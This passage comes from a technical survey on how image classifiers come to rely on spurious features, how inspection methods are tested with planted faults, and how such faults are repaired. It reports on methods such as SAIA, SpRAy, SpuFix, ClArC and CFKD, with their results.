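The effect of training data is clearest when the network design stays the same. ConvNeXt-L scored 0.803 when trained only on ImageNet, 0.910 when trained on ImageNet-21k and then ImageNet, and 0.943 when trained only on ImageNet-21k. ImageNet-21k has a separate class for flags, as it does for bird feeders, and this helps a network tell flags from flagpoles. Most networks lost part of this advantage during the later training on ImageNet, but two networks with the Swin design gained from it.

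Even networks first trained on ImageNet-21k could score as low as 0.5 on classes such as "flagpole" and "bakery". These networks are several years old, so the scores are better evidence about the effect of training data than about current classifiers.

### How the selection of images affects the score

Spurious ImageNet includes a picture with a feeder or flag only if it fooled at least two of the four chosen networks, so those four mislabel at least half of the images on average. This puts them at a disadvantage compared with other networks, which may partly explain why ConvNeXt-B, one of the four, scored 0.802 while the less accurate ResNet-50 scored 0.851. The robust network is at a further disadvantage because it was also used to rank the candidates.

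For the same reason, the dataset can't show how often an ordinary picture of a feeder would fool a network. In a small check, Neuhaus and colleagues collected ten pictures each of bird feeders, of buildings and canals without a gondola, and of US flags without a flagpole, choosing them without consulting any network. The robust network labelled 6 of the feeder pictures "hummingbird", 8 of the canal pictures "gondola" and 7 of the flag pictures "flagpole".

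The fault is therefore not a product of the selection. But with ten images, the rate for feeders could be anywhere between 31% and 83%. An inspector who studies one class can estimate the rate better by collecting a hundred or more spurious-only images without looking at the network's predictions. This also allows a fair comparison of two networks.

### Changing a picture with an image generator

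Inspectors can't always find photographs that test their suspicion. They may want the same crab on sand and on stone, with nothing else changed. An image generator can produce such pairs, which are called counterfactual images because they show what the picture would look like if one thing were different.

Most current methods use a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes the noise step by step, guided by a text. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023), in *DiG-IN*, use a version in which the starting noise and the encoded text fully determine the picture. A program can therefore calculate how to adjust both so that the picture raises a chosen number in the classifier. In simplified form, to find out what would turn picture x₀ into class k, it maximises

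log pₖ(x) − w · ‖(1 − S) ⊙ (x − x₀)‖²

where pₖ is the classifier's probability for class k and S is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere. The second term penalises changes to the background, and w sets how heavily. The object itself is free to change.

To test a spurious feature, the method protects the object and lets the background change:

φⱼ(x) − w · ‖S ⊙ (x − x₀)‖²

Strengthening one feature of the class "fiddler crab" added sand to the picture, and weakening it removed the sand. The crab hardly changed, but the classifier's confidence in "fiddler crab" changed greatly. Another feature had the same effect with dry grass in pictures of prairie chickens.

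Augustin and colleagues also added spurious features to pictures of other classes. They altered pictures of a fireboat and an alligator to increase a component of the "great white shark" score. This changed the surface of the water, and the classifier then labelled both pictures "great white shark", even though the fireboat and the alligator were still visible and no part of a shark had appeared.

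A higher class score is expected in such tests because the feature or component is one of the terms in that score. The tests are useful for showing what visibly changed in the picture and whether that change was enough to alter the label.

The same program can search for pictures on which two classifiers disagree most. Augustin and colleagues compared an ordinary ImageNet classifier with CLIP, which classifies a picture by comparing it with the names of the classes. The generated pictures suggested that CLIP labels waffles "waffle iron" and a spoon on a wooden table "wooden spoon". The researchers then found real photographs on which CLIP made the same errors, which is stronger evidence than the generated pictures. CLIP also labelled 14% of ImageNet's viaducts "steel arch bridge". Counterfactuals for some of these errors changed the shape of the arch, so CLIP seems to rely on that shape,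 even when the bridge is made of stone.

### When the generator changes too much

A counterfactual test is valid only if nothing relevant changes except the suspected feature. In a user study, 30 volunteers compared DiG-IN with an earlier diffusion method that requires an adversarially robust classifier.

| | Earlier method | DiG-IN |
|---|---|---|
| Looks realistic | 40.4% | 76.0% |
| Shows meaningful features of the new class | 63.7% | 81.3% |
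| Changes mainly the object | 73.8% | 89.1% |
| Preferred overall | 18.1% | 59.5% |

Even with the better method, in about one in nine ratings the rater did not confirm that the change was mainly to the object. The study also left out pictures for which either method failed to reach a confidence of 0.8, so it doesn't show how often the methods fail.

Augustin and colleagues describe several such failures. If the program marks the object's outline wrongly, it protects the wrong part of the picture. When they asked for a Clumber, a breed of spaniel, the generator didn't associate the word with a dog and at first produced a person. In another case, they tried to turn a polar bear into an American black bear, but the whole structure of the picture changed. The generator may also be unable to draw an unusual feature, so the inspector could miss a real fault.

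An inspector can catch the obvious cases by comparing the two pictures side by side. For subtler ones, the inspector can make many pairs from different starting pictures and check whether the score changes with the suspected feature in most of them. Where real photographs exist, the final conclusion should be based on them.

### An agent that forms and tests hypotheses

All these tests need someone to suggest a feature first. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, gave both jobs to an AI agent called SAIA, which ran on the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agent receives a vision model and a concept, such as "teddy bear", and works in rounds:

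1. It looks at the dataset images with the highest scores and lists possible explanations.
2. It writes short programs that generate or edit pictures, reads the model's scores, and revises the list until it settles on a conclusion.
3. A separate language model writes descriptions of ten pictures that should score high if the conclusion is right, and ten that should score low.
4. An image generator produces the pictures. If the average scores of the two groups are too close, the agent studies the exceptions and starts another round.

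In one run, the agent first concluded that a model scored teddy bears higher in educational settings. But the highest-scoring test pictures showed a child playing with the bear, so the agent investigated that explanation instead. Most runs ended after two to four rounds, out of a maximum of ten.

To test whether such conclusions are right, Li and colleagues built a benchmark of 130 models known to rely on 18 kinds of attribute, such as colour, material, setting, and the age or gender of a person in the picture. Each combines an existing model that scores the object with another that checks for the attribute, and lowers the score by an adjustable amount if the attribute is missing. For example, a "bird" model might give its full score only to birds on a beach.

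A language model judge then compared SAIA's descriptions with those of three alternatives: a single description of the top-scoring images, an agent without step 4, and the best of ten such agents. When the reliance was strong, the judge chose SAIA's description in 59% to 62% of comparisons, a modest lead over the 50% that would mean no difference. The descriptions also predicted the models' scores better over successive rounds, but they remained less accurate when the reliance was weak or the combination was unusual, such as an apron model that gives higher scores to men.

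Models that depended on two attributes were harder. SAIA found both attributes in four of five models that required both at once, such as a wooden bench on a beach. When either attribute was enough, it found both in only one of five models and neither in three. Li and colleagues suggest that the agent stops too early once it has found one attribute. This weakness matters for classifiers because a class score is a sum, so several spurious features can each raise it.

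SAIA depends on its image generator, so in one experiment the researchers deliberately deleted the description from half of the requests to the generator. SAIA detected the problem in 80% of the affected trials. Another experiment used a model that responded more strongly to ties when men wore them. SAIA needed more rounds when the generator produced mostly images of men, probably because it then had few pictures for comparison.

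SAIA also examined two widely used models. It concluded that CLIP recognises teachers partly by the classroom, and that YOLOv8, an object detector, recognises pedestrians partly by the crosswalk. Both effects had the same direction in real photographs as in generated pictures, but not the same size. The difference in average score for teachers was 0.05 on generated pictures and 0.02 on real ones, while for pedestrians it was 0.21 and 0.42.

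A full run of ten rounds cost about $3, and each round took 10 to 20 minutes. At three 15-minute rounds per class, inspecting all of ImageNet would take about a month on one graphics card.

The benchmark leaves out the fault that is hardest to find by other means. Its models always give a low score when the object is missing, so none of them has a harmful spurious feature. The agent's check would also miss this fault, because the object appears in both groups of test pictures. SAIA could thus detect that a classifier gives higher scores to hummingbirds at feeders, but miss that it labels a feeder alone as a hummingbird. An inspector can test for this by adding a third group to step 4, with the suspected feature in every picture and the object in none.

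## Checking the inspection with faults planted on purpose

If an inspection finds nothing wrong with a class, either the class is sound or the method failed to detect a fault. SpRAy found no group for the lead letter "L" in the hand X-rays, so an inspector who used only SpRAy would have passed a network that relied on the letter. A clean result means little until the inspector knows how often the method finds faults of the kind in question. Nobody can measure this rate on real networks, because nobody has a full list of their faults. Researchers therefore plant faults on purpose, so that they know which ones the method should find. Denain and Steinhardt (2022) call this practice "counterauditing" in *Auditing Visualizations*.

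### Running the test

To find out whether a method would detect something like the bird feeder, a team could proceed as follows:

1. Choose a fault that resembles the real one, such as an object added to 15% of the training images of one class and to no others.
2. Train several networks on the altered images and several on the originals, with different random seeds.
3. Check that the first group learned the fault and the second did not.
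4. Give all the networks to an inspector in random order, without revealing the fault or which networks have it.
5. Have the inspector write down which classes look faulty and why before seeing the answers.
6. Count the detections, where the inspector named the planted feature in the right class, and the false alarms, where the inspector flagged a sound class.

The third step is necessary because networks don't learn every coincidence in their training data. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, measure this with a spurious score. They take images that lack the planted signal and that the network does not assign to class k, add the signal, and calculate

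spurious score = images the network now labels k / all images tested

A network counted as faulty if it scored above 0.85, and as sound if it scored below 0.1 for every signal and class. These cutoffs leave out faults of medium strength, such as the robust network's tendency to label some, but not all, ordinary feeder pictures "hummingbird".

A team can vary the strength of a planted fault by changing how many training images carry the signal, as *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) does with a patch tied to the class "dog", or by saving copies of the network at different stages of training. He, Chen and colleagues (2023) use the second method in *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* to check whether heatmaps cover more of a planted trigger as the network comes to depend on it. In one example, the correlation between coverage and dependence was 0.98 for a simple gradient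 method and 0.61 for LIME, which explains a prediction by altering parts of the input.

He and colleagues designed this test because the usual test, which deletes whatever a method marks as important, can mislead. For a network that detects vulnerable program code, deleting a random 20% of words lowered the score by 88%, more than the 72% drop from deleting the 20% that either of two methods ranked highest.

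### Birds on sky and dogs on bamboo

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted a background fault in a small network trained to tell birds from dogs. They placed every bird in the training images against sky and every dog against a bamboo forest. Shown only the backgrounds, the network still gave the matching label 97% of the time, so it had learned to use the background.

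They then made heatmaps with 15 methods and compared them with a mask that covered only the background. Most of the heatmaps showed the fault. On a scale where 1 means identical, 13 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 and two scored below 0.1. In a more lenient comparison, which weighted the mask by each method's own heatmap of the empty background, all 15 scored between 0.78 and 0.98.

To see whether people would act on such heatmaps, the researchers asked 54 participants to play quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. Participants saw photographs of four dog breeds at a time, with the network's predictions and heatmaps. They rated whether they would recommend the network for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings for three kinds of heatmap.

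| Network | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relies on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained with wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Participants rejected the network with wrong labels mainly because of its predictions, not its heatmaps. They rejected the network whose top layer had random weights, and the one that had to classify breeds missing from its training data, for the same reason. With the background fault, most participants noticed that the heatmaps did not mark the part of the image they expected, but they did not firmly reject the network, and some still recommended it. When the heatmaps came from Integrated Gradients, this network's median rating was the same as that of the sound network.

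A network that relies on the background usually answers correctly when the background matches, so the participants probably had only the heatmaps as evidence against it. The researchers caution that people may rely less on predictions in tasks where they can't judge the answers themselves.

The study also includes a check that requires no planted fault. The researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the top. Heatmaps from several methods, including guided backpropagation and one version of layer-wise relevance propagation, hardly changed, so they can't show how the upper layers arrive at a class. An inspector should run this check on a heatmap method before clustering its results.

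### Confirming a known signal and revealing an unknown one

In a 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues tested whether explanations help when the inspector hasn't been told what to look for. They used X-rays of hands and knees, and photographs of dogs. In each faulty network, they tied a single class to one of three signals: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes, or a blurred background.

The tests covered four kinds of heatmap and two other methods, TCAV and influence functions. TCAV measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept that the user defines with example images. Influence functions rank the training images by their effect on a prediction.

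The table gives similarity scores for the heatmaps of hand X-rays, with the tag as the signal. The first column of numbers covers three gradient-based methods.

| Heatmaps compared | What a high score means | Gradient methods | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty network on tagged images, with a mask of the tag | The method shows a known signal | 0.65–0.67 | 0.81 |
| Faulty and sound networks, both on untagged images | An unknown signal stays hidden | 0.35–0.39 | 0.75 |
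| Faulty and sound networks, both on tagged images | False alarms are likely | 0.51–0.55 | 0.68 |
| Sound network on tagged images, with a mask of the tag | False alarms are likely | 0.46–0.56 | 0.61 |

All the methods marked the tag when the network relied on it, but they also marked it, somewhat less clearly, when the network did not. Guided backpropagation was the best at showing a known tag and the most prone to false alarms. It may outline conspicuous shapes regardless of how the network uses them, which would explain both results and why randomizing the network's weights hardly changed its heatmaps. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur.

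The second row is harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that heatmaps of untagged images give no sign of an unknown tag, but for the gradient methods, the two networks' heatmaps were only weakly similar. Two sound networks might differ just as much, though, and an inspector with only one network has nothing to compare it with.

TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers supplied them as concepts, but it struggled with the blur. It was less prone to false alarms than the heatmaps. When the researchers supplied only ordinary concepts, a statistical test could not distinguish the faulty network from the sound one. Influence functions ranked more tagged training images near the top for the faulty network than for the sound one, but an inspector has to start from a tagged image to see this, and so must already suspect the tag.

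Another 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, rated networks on the same five-point scale. The researchers told one group about possible spurious signals but not the other. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Sound network, not told | Faulty network, not told | Sound network, told | Faulty network, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
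| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only participants who used TCAV and knew about the possible signals rejected the faulty network. Uninformed participants rated it one point lower with heatmaps or TCAV than with predictions alone, so the explanations were of some use to them. But their median rating with these explanations was still 3, the middle of the scale, which would hardly stop anyone from using the network.

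Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022) report more success in *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*. They built an interactive tool with several kinds of explanation and watched 18 machine learning practitioners use it to look for bugs in image classifiers, and two thirds succeeded. The practitioners asked questions as they explored, and combined visual and textual explanations in no fixed order. Being able to follow up a suspicion may partly explain the better result, since Adebayo and colleagues' participants judged a fixed set of explanations. The tasks also differed, so the success rates are not directly comparable.

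### A method's record on one fault and on another

Denain and Steinhardt tested five visualisation methods on 24 altered versions of ResNet-50. For each picture, they compared the altered network's visualisation with those of 12 normal networks that differed only in their random seeds:

anomaly score = average distance to the normal visualisations / average distance among the normal visualisations

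A method counted as detecting an altered network if the network's average score over 50 pictures was higher than that of every normal network. Comparing it with all the normal networks accounts for the ordinary differences between them.

All five methods detected drastic changes, such as training on very noisy images. In the main comparison, none detected any of the three networks that were each trained without one class, such as "backpack". With other ways of measuring distance, the best methods detected one of the three. A table of per-class accuracy would have revealed all three, because accuracy on the missing class was zero.

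No method was best for every fault. Integrated Gradients detected all four networks that had learned from pictures with the class number printed in a corner, but only one of six networks with a planted trigger. A method that synthesises pictures of what a layer responds to detected only one of the first four networks, but all six with a trigger. Denain and Steinhardt made their tests easy on purpose, so a method's failure is more informative than its success.

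In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted faults more like the empty bird feeder. They gave a ResNet-50 twelve triggers, each tied to one ImageNet class. A smiley sticker usually made the network label an image "bullfrog", and a fork made it label an image "cicada" about 31% of the time.

Nine tools then produced images meant to reveal each trigger. They were given the affected class but no pictures of the trigger. For each tool, 100 people tried to pick the trigger from eight options, so guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time. No tool helped people choose correctly more than half the time overall. None worked well for triggers that changed the style of the whole picture, such as a wood-grain texture. People did best when they saw the images from all nine tools together, though the lead was not statistically significant.

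The people in this test chose from a list that always contained the right answer, which a real inspector would not have. The test also did not measure false alarms. Casper and colleagues add that planted triggers tend to be unusually strong associations, so real faults may be harder to find. *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024) describes a stricter follow-up in which entrants had to guess four triggers that the organisers revealed only afterwards.

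### Methods that suggest their own candidates

Many of the methods that did badly in these tests explain one picture at a time or test a concept that the user supplies. TCAV, for example, can't suggest a hospital tag that nobody has thought of. Class-level methods answer part of the criticism because they can suggest possible faults that the user hasn't thought of. The principal components of the "hummingbird" score produced a picture of a feeder, and SpRAy separated the watermarked horses, before anyone had named either fault. But a person still has to recognise what the picture or group shows, decide that it is not part of the class object, and act on it. Adebayo and colleagues' participants hesitated even when heatmaps pointed to the wrong part of the image.

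In 2026, Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy on networks with known faults. They built small datasets in which a spurious feature nearly always matched the class, with ten exceptions per affected class among 1,000 images. They also used one medical dataset with a naturally occurring fault.

| Spurious feature | Task | Datasets on which SpRAy gave usable groups |
|---|---|---|
| Background brightness | Judge the brightness of a square | 2 of 2 |
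| Opacity of a watermark | Recognise smiling faces | 1 of 2 |
| Colour cast from a hospital's equipment | Recognise cancer in tissue | 1 of 2 |
| Gender | Recognise blond hair | 0 of 2 |
| Size of an ovarian follicle (natural fault) | Judge its stage of growth | 1 of 1 |

Even the usable groups could be inaccurate. In the watermark dataset, SpRAy put 30 unsmiling faces into the rare group, but only 6 belonged there, and it missed 4 others that did. Automatic clustering almost never produced usable groups, so the researchers drew the boundaries by hand, knowing what they were looking for. They doubt that someone without that knowledge would find the same groups. The test also doesn't measure the rate of false alarms, because all the networks had learned from faulty data.

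SpRAy picked out two features that nobody had planted. It grouped together tissue images with a black bar across them, which occurred only in the healthy class, and it grouped faces by background colour. Both were candidate faults that nobody had named, but they also distracted from the planted ones. Delzer and Bender did not test whether the networks relied on either feature.

*Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) tested sound classifiers with and without shortcuts. It planted five kinds of coincidence in the training data and found four cases of shortcut learning. The method clearly identified three and described the fourth, wind, only as a continuous sound. It raised no false alarms on networks without shortcuts. With so few cases, the true rate of clear detection could be anywhere between 30% and 95%. The 130 models that Li and colleagues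 built to test their AI agent offer a larger sample, but each has a planted dependency, so they can't show how often a method raises false alarms on models without faults.

### How many flagged classes are faulty

Even a method that does well in a test with planted faults can be wrong about most of the classes it flags, because sound classes usually outnumber faulty ones. If 100 of a network's 1,000 classes are faulty, and the method flags 80% of the faulty classes and 15% of the sound ones, it flags 80 faulty classes and 135 sound ones.

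| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty classes | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Sound classes | 135 | 765 | 900 |
| All classes | 215 | 785 | 1,000 |

Only 80 of the 215 flagged classes, or 37%, are truly faulty. In general, if p is the share of faulty classes, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of flagged classes that are faulty is

d · p / (d · p + f · (1 − p))

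A flag raises the probability that a class has a fault from 10% to 37%, which justifies further tests but not a repair. For an unflagged class, the probability falls to 20 in 785, or about 2.5%. If the method detected only 15% of faults of a certain kind, which is also its false-alarm rate, an unflagged class would still have a 10% chance of having such a fault.

Reducing false alarms helps more here than improving detection. If the false-alarm rate were 5%, 64% of the flagged classes would be faulty, compared with only 43% if detection were perfect and the false-alarm rate stayed at its original level. These percentages also depend on the share of all classes that are faulty, which the inspector can only estimate. If that share were 1%, about one flagged class in 20 would be faulty.

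Rates measured in a small test are uncertain. If an inspector finds eight of ten planted faults, the Wilson interval for the detection rate runs from 49% to 94%. In the example, the share of flagged classes that are faulty would then be between 27% and 41%.

A second check of the flagged classes can remove many of the false alarms. If it had the same error rates as the first and made its errors independently, it would keep 64 of the 80 faulty classes and about 20 of the 135 sound ones, so 76% of the remaining classes would be faulty. But two methods that use the same features will probably share some mistakes, so a better second check uses different evidence, such as real photographs of the suspected feature without the class object.

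## Repairing one class without breaking the others

Once tests confirm that feeders trigger the label "hummingbird", a developer can change the training data, the final layer, the internal features or the training objective. The aim is a network that no longer labels empty feeders "hummingbird" but still recognises hummingbirds and the other classes.

Most repair methods require knowing which images contain the spurious feature. A group label records an image's class and whether the feature is present, so two classes and one feature give four groups, as in Waterbirds. ImageNet has no such labels, so someone would have to label about 1,300 training images per class.

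| What changes | Method | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Final layer, one class only | Subtract the spurious part of the class score | A list of spurious components, but no image labels |
| Final layer, all classes | Retrain it on equally large groups | Group labels for a small set of images |
| Training objective | Give the worst group the most weight | Group labels for all training and validation images |
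| Training objective | Penalise sensitivity to the feature | Enough labelled images to locate the feature inside the network |
| Internal features | Project the feature out | The same |
| Data | Add or remove objects in the pictures | Outlines of the objects, or a substitute for them |
| Data | Generate pictures that expose the fault and have a teacher label them | An image generator and a teacher, but no group labels |

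The group methods also need pictures in every group. They suit the confusion between fireboats and fountains, because ImageNet has pictures of both with water jets, but not the feeder problem, because ImageNet has almost no pictures of feeders outside the class "hummingbird". A developer would have to collect pictures of feeders without hummingbirds or choose another method.

### Subtracting the spurious part of one class score

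SpuFix, the repair method of Neuhaus and colleagues, acts on the principal components that a person has marked as spurious. It replaces the class score with

sₖ(x) − Σ max(αₗ(x), 0)

where αₗ(x) is again the contribution of component l, and the sum covers only the spurious components of class k. In the invented hummingbird example, the feeder component contributes 4.08 points when a feeder is present and −0.72 when it isn't. SpuFix lowers the score of an empty feeder from 4.3 to 0.22 and leaves a bird in flight at 5.5. If it also removed the negative contributions, every picture without a feeder would gain 0.72 points for "hummingbird".

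The score for the blurred bird at a feeder drops from 5.5 to 1.42, so the network may now miss it. Neuhaus and colleagues saw this effect in practice in classes such as "puck" and "balance beam", where the object often lies outside the cropped test picture and the network had been using the surroundings to get the label right.

To repair a different network, SpuFix searches that network's weighted features ψ̃ₖ for the direction that varies most closely with the original component over the training images of the class. Up to its length, this direction is

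b = Σ (ψ̃ₖ(x) − class average) · αₗ(x)

SpuFix then cuts off the positive contribution along b. The table gives the scores on Spurious ImageNet, where 1 is a perfect score.

| Network | Score before | Score after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 0.630 | 0.763 | 57.4% | 56.8% |
| ConvNeXt-L, trained on ImageNet | 0.803 | 0.819 | 84.8% | 84.8% |
| VOLO-D5, trained on ImageNet | 0.882 | 0.907 | 87.1% | 87.1% |
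| BEiT-L, first trained on ImageNet-21k | 0.921 | 0.927 | 88.6% | 88.6% |
| ViT-L, first trained on captioned pictures | 0.912 | 0.914 | 88.2% | 88.2% |

The gains on stronger networks are small, probably because those networks already relied less on the features and because the matched direction is an approximation. The large gain on the robust ResNet-50 somewhat overstates the benefit of SpuFix, because Neuhaus and colleagues picked the test photographs by ranking candidates on the same components that SpuFix cuts.

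Applying SpuFix to a single class can only lower that class's score. Any image of another class that the network labelled correctly before the repair will therefore still be labelled correctly, though accuracy on the repaired class may fall.

### Rebalancing the groups

Deep feature reweighting, or DFR, assumes that the network has learned the core feature but gives it too little weight. The developer assembles a set with the same number of images from each group and retrains only the final layer on it. In this set the spurious feature no longer predicts the class, so training shifts weight to features that do. The smallest group limits the size of the set, so if there are four groups and the smallest has eight images, the set has 32. These images should preferably be new to the network, because it may have memorised its training images, which would leave no errors to learn from.

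Group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO, changes what training tries to achieve. Ordinary training minimises the average error over all images, so a rare group hardly counts. Group DRO instead minimises

the largest value, over all groups g, of (average loss in g + C/√n_g)

where the loss measures how wrong the network's answers are and n_g is the number of images in the group. The second term gives small groups extra weight, because networks usually do worse on new images from them. With C = 1, it adds 0.35 for a group of 8 images and 0.05 for a group of 392. In practice, the algorithm trains on all groups at once and gradually increases the weight of those with high losses.

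A large network can also satisfy the group DRO objective by memorising the few images in the rare group. Group DRO therefore needs a strong penalty on large weights or early stopping.

### Removing a feature inside the network

Class artifact compensation, or ClArC, is a family of methods that locate the spurious feature as a direction in one of the network's layers. The developer takes images of a single class, some with the feature and some without, and compares the layer's activity between the two groups. In one version, the direction v is the average activity with the feature minus the average without it, scaled to length one. Using several classes would mix the feature with differences between the classes.

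Projective ClArC, or P-ClArC, replaces the layer's activity a with

a − ⟨v, a − z⟩ · v

where z is the average activity of images without the feature. Every image then has the same value along v, so the later layers can't use the feature to tell images apart.

This works well only if v is at right angles to everything the network should keep. Suppose a layer has two numbers, one for the bird and one for the feeder, and a picture has the values (2, 4). With z = (2, 0) and v = (0, 1), the projection returns (2, 0), which removes the feeder and keeps the bird. If the estimated direction is tilted to (0.6, 0.8), the projection returns (0.08, 1.44), which removes nearly all the evidence for the bird and leaves some of the feeder.

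Right-reason ClArC, or RR-ClArC, leaves the activity alone and retrains the network with an added penalty:

loss = ordinary loss + λ · (∇ₐ(m · s(a)) · v)²

The term in brackets measures how much the class scores s change when the activity moves a little in the direction v, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The list m has one entry per class, and setting an entry to zero exempts that class from the penalty. A developer can therefore penalise the feeder's effect on "hummingbird" without penalising its effect on other classes.

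### Adding pictures that break the link

A developer can also add pictures in which the object and the spurious feature occur separately. *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations* (Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar, 2021) studied a network that detects tennis rackets in everyday photographs. The network found 86.6% of the rackets when a person was in the picture and 41.2% when nobody was. Hiding the people changed its prediction 63% of the time.

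Their method, SPIRE, adds and removes objects until the spurious object no longer predicts the class. In a collection of 200 images where 90% of the pictures with people also show a racket, it works like this:

| Picture shows | Original images | After SPIRE |
|---|---|---|
| Racket and person | 90 | 90 |
| Racket only | 10 | 90 |
| Person only | 10 | 90 |
| Neither | 90 | 90 |

The edits can create a new fault. If a developer covers people with grey boxes only in pictures of rackets, a grey box perfectly predicts a racket. SPIRE is designed to spread the traces of editing equally over pictures with and without the object.

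Plumb and colleagues applied SPIRE to 29 spurious patterns in COCO, a large public collection of photographs with outlined objects. They retrained only the part of the final layer that belongs to each affected class. Average precision rose from 46.2% to 47.3% on balanced data and fell from 64.1% to 63.7% on the original data. On a separate collection of objects in unusual settings, it rose from 38.9% to 41.3%. The gain was much larger for a network that recognised runways by the aeroplanes on them. Its average precision rose from 48.9% to 83.2% on balanced data and fell by 2.2 points on the original data.

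SPIRE requires the developer to know the spurious object. Counterfactual knowledge distillation, or CFKD, does not. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, describe these steps:

1. An image generator changes a training picture just enough for the network to change its answer.
2. A teacher, such as a human expert, judges whether the object itself has changed.
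3. If only something else has changed, the picture keeps its original label and joins the training set.
4. The developer retrains the network on the enlarged set and repeats the process if necessary.

Given a picture of a hummingbird at a feeder, the generator might remove the feeder and leave the bird. The teacher would still classify the result as a hummingbird, so the network would get a new picture of a hummingbird without a feeder. The method works even if the original data contain no such pictures.

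The repair depends on both the teacher and the generator. In an experiment with artificial pictures of squares, a teacher who answered at random reduced the network to guessing. In a harder version of the task, average accuracy over the groups rose from 51.1% to 94.5% with the chosen generator, but two of the three alternative generators produced no improvement. The method also takes a lot of computation when there are many classes, because the generator handles one change of class at a time.

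### Five methods on nine small datasets

In their 2026 reproduction study, Delzer and Bender compared DFR, Group DRO, P-ClArC, RR-ClArC and CFKD on the same faulty networks. They reused the tasks from their test of SpRAy: squares, smiles, blond hair, cancer and follicles, each with its own spurious feature.

Every task except the follicle task used two constructed datasets of 1,000 images each, with 800 for training and 200 for validation. Each class had 500 images. In the symmetric version, the feature was present in 2% of one class and 98% of the other, so two of the four groups were rare. In the asymmetric version, it was present in half of one class and 2% of the other, so only one group was rare. Each rare group had eight training images and two validation images. The follicle dataset has 1,507 images and is naturally imbalanced, with 93 training images in its smallest group.

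The original networks scored well on validation images drawn from the same mix. The one trained on the symmetric cancer data reached 99% there, but only 9.2% on the worst group of a balanced test set. The next table gives the percent test accuracy averaged over the four groups. The methods received correct group labels, except for CFKD, which doesn't use them. The averages in the last two rows are calculated from the individual results.

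| Dataset | Before | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 94.5 | 79.6 | 78.6 | 61.3 | 52.1 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 91.5 | 92.4 | 85.2 | 77.1 | 73.9 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 79.6 | 68.7 | 65.9 | 56.3 | 57.5 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | 86.6 | 80.5 | 65.6 | 64.0 | 58.2 |
| Blond hair, symmetric | 72.7 | 79.1 | 74.5 | 74.4 | 73.0 | 73.1 |
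| Blond hair, asymmetric | 76.2 | 87.2 | 78.6 | 77.1 | 77.2 | 76.9 |
| Cancer, symmetric | 55.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 | 72.1 | 72.6 | 63.2 |
| Cancer, asymmetric | 75.4 | 75.4 | 75.1 | 81.5 | 81.0 | 81.8 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 83.9 | 79.8 | 76.6 | 79.2 | 82.7 |
| Average | 64.7 | 84.1 | 78.9 | 75.2 | 71.3 | 68.8 |
| Average of the worst groups | 22.3 | 63.4 | 60.5 | 47.9 | 48.4 | 35.8 |

CFKD did best on six of the nine datasets. Networks with asymmetric faults usually finished with higher accuracy, but mainly because they started higher, and no method consistently did better on one kind of fault than the other. CFKD failed only on the asymmetric cancer dataset, where worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. Delzer and Bender could not find the cause, partly because only a specialist can judge whether a generated picture of tissue is right.

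CFKD had an advantage in this comparison because its teacher was another network, trained on balanced data that the other methods never received. Bender also helped to invent CFKD. CFKD's five results in the 2025 paper reappear here unchanged to the decimal, so they probably come from the same runs and are not an independent confirmation.

DFR had the opposite problem, because it had no new images to learn from and, on most datasets, the network already labelled all 32 of its retraining images correctly. On the follicles, it had 372 images, some of which the network still mislabelled, and it gained ten points. A developer with a few hundred new, labelled images per group could therefore expect more from DFR than its average here suggests.

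SpRAy produced usable group labels for only five of the nine datasets. With those labels, P-ClArC still improved every network, but RR-ClArC fell from 79.8% to 68.8% on the follicles, which is worse than no repair. Every task in the study has two classes and one spurious feature, and every network is a ResNet-18, a small design, so the results give little evidence about side effects on a thousand classes.

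### Choosing a repaired network with two validation images

Every method has settings, such as the strength of the penalty or the layer in which ClArC looks for the direction. Developers usually try many combinations and keep the network that does best on validation images. If a rare group has only two validation images, its accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so one image moves the average over four groups by 12.5 points.

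A useless candidate can easily be selected by chance. A network that labels rare images correctly half the time has a one in four chance of getting both rare images right. In the symmetric datasets, which have two rare groups, it has a one in 16 chance of getting all four right. If a developer tries 100 such candidates and their errors are independent, about six will look perfect on the rare groups.

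In Delzer and Bender's experiments on the asymmetric blond-hair dataset, P-ClArC did best on validation images when it worked directly after the first layer, but best on test images at an intermediate layer. On the follicles, the selected P-ClArC network scored 76.6%, while changing only the way it computed the direction would have given 81.1%. When the validation labels came from SpRAy, the validation scores of the RR-ClArC follicle networks were no use for predicting their test scores.

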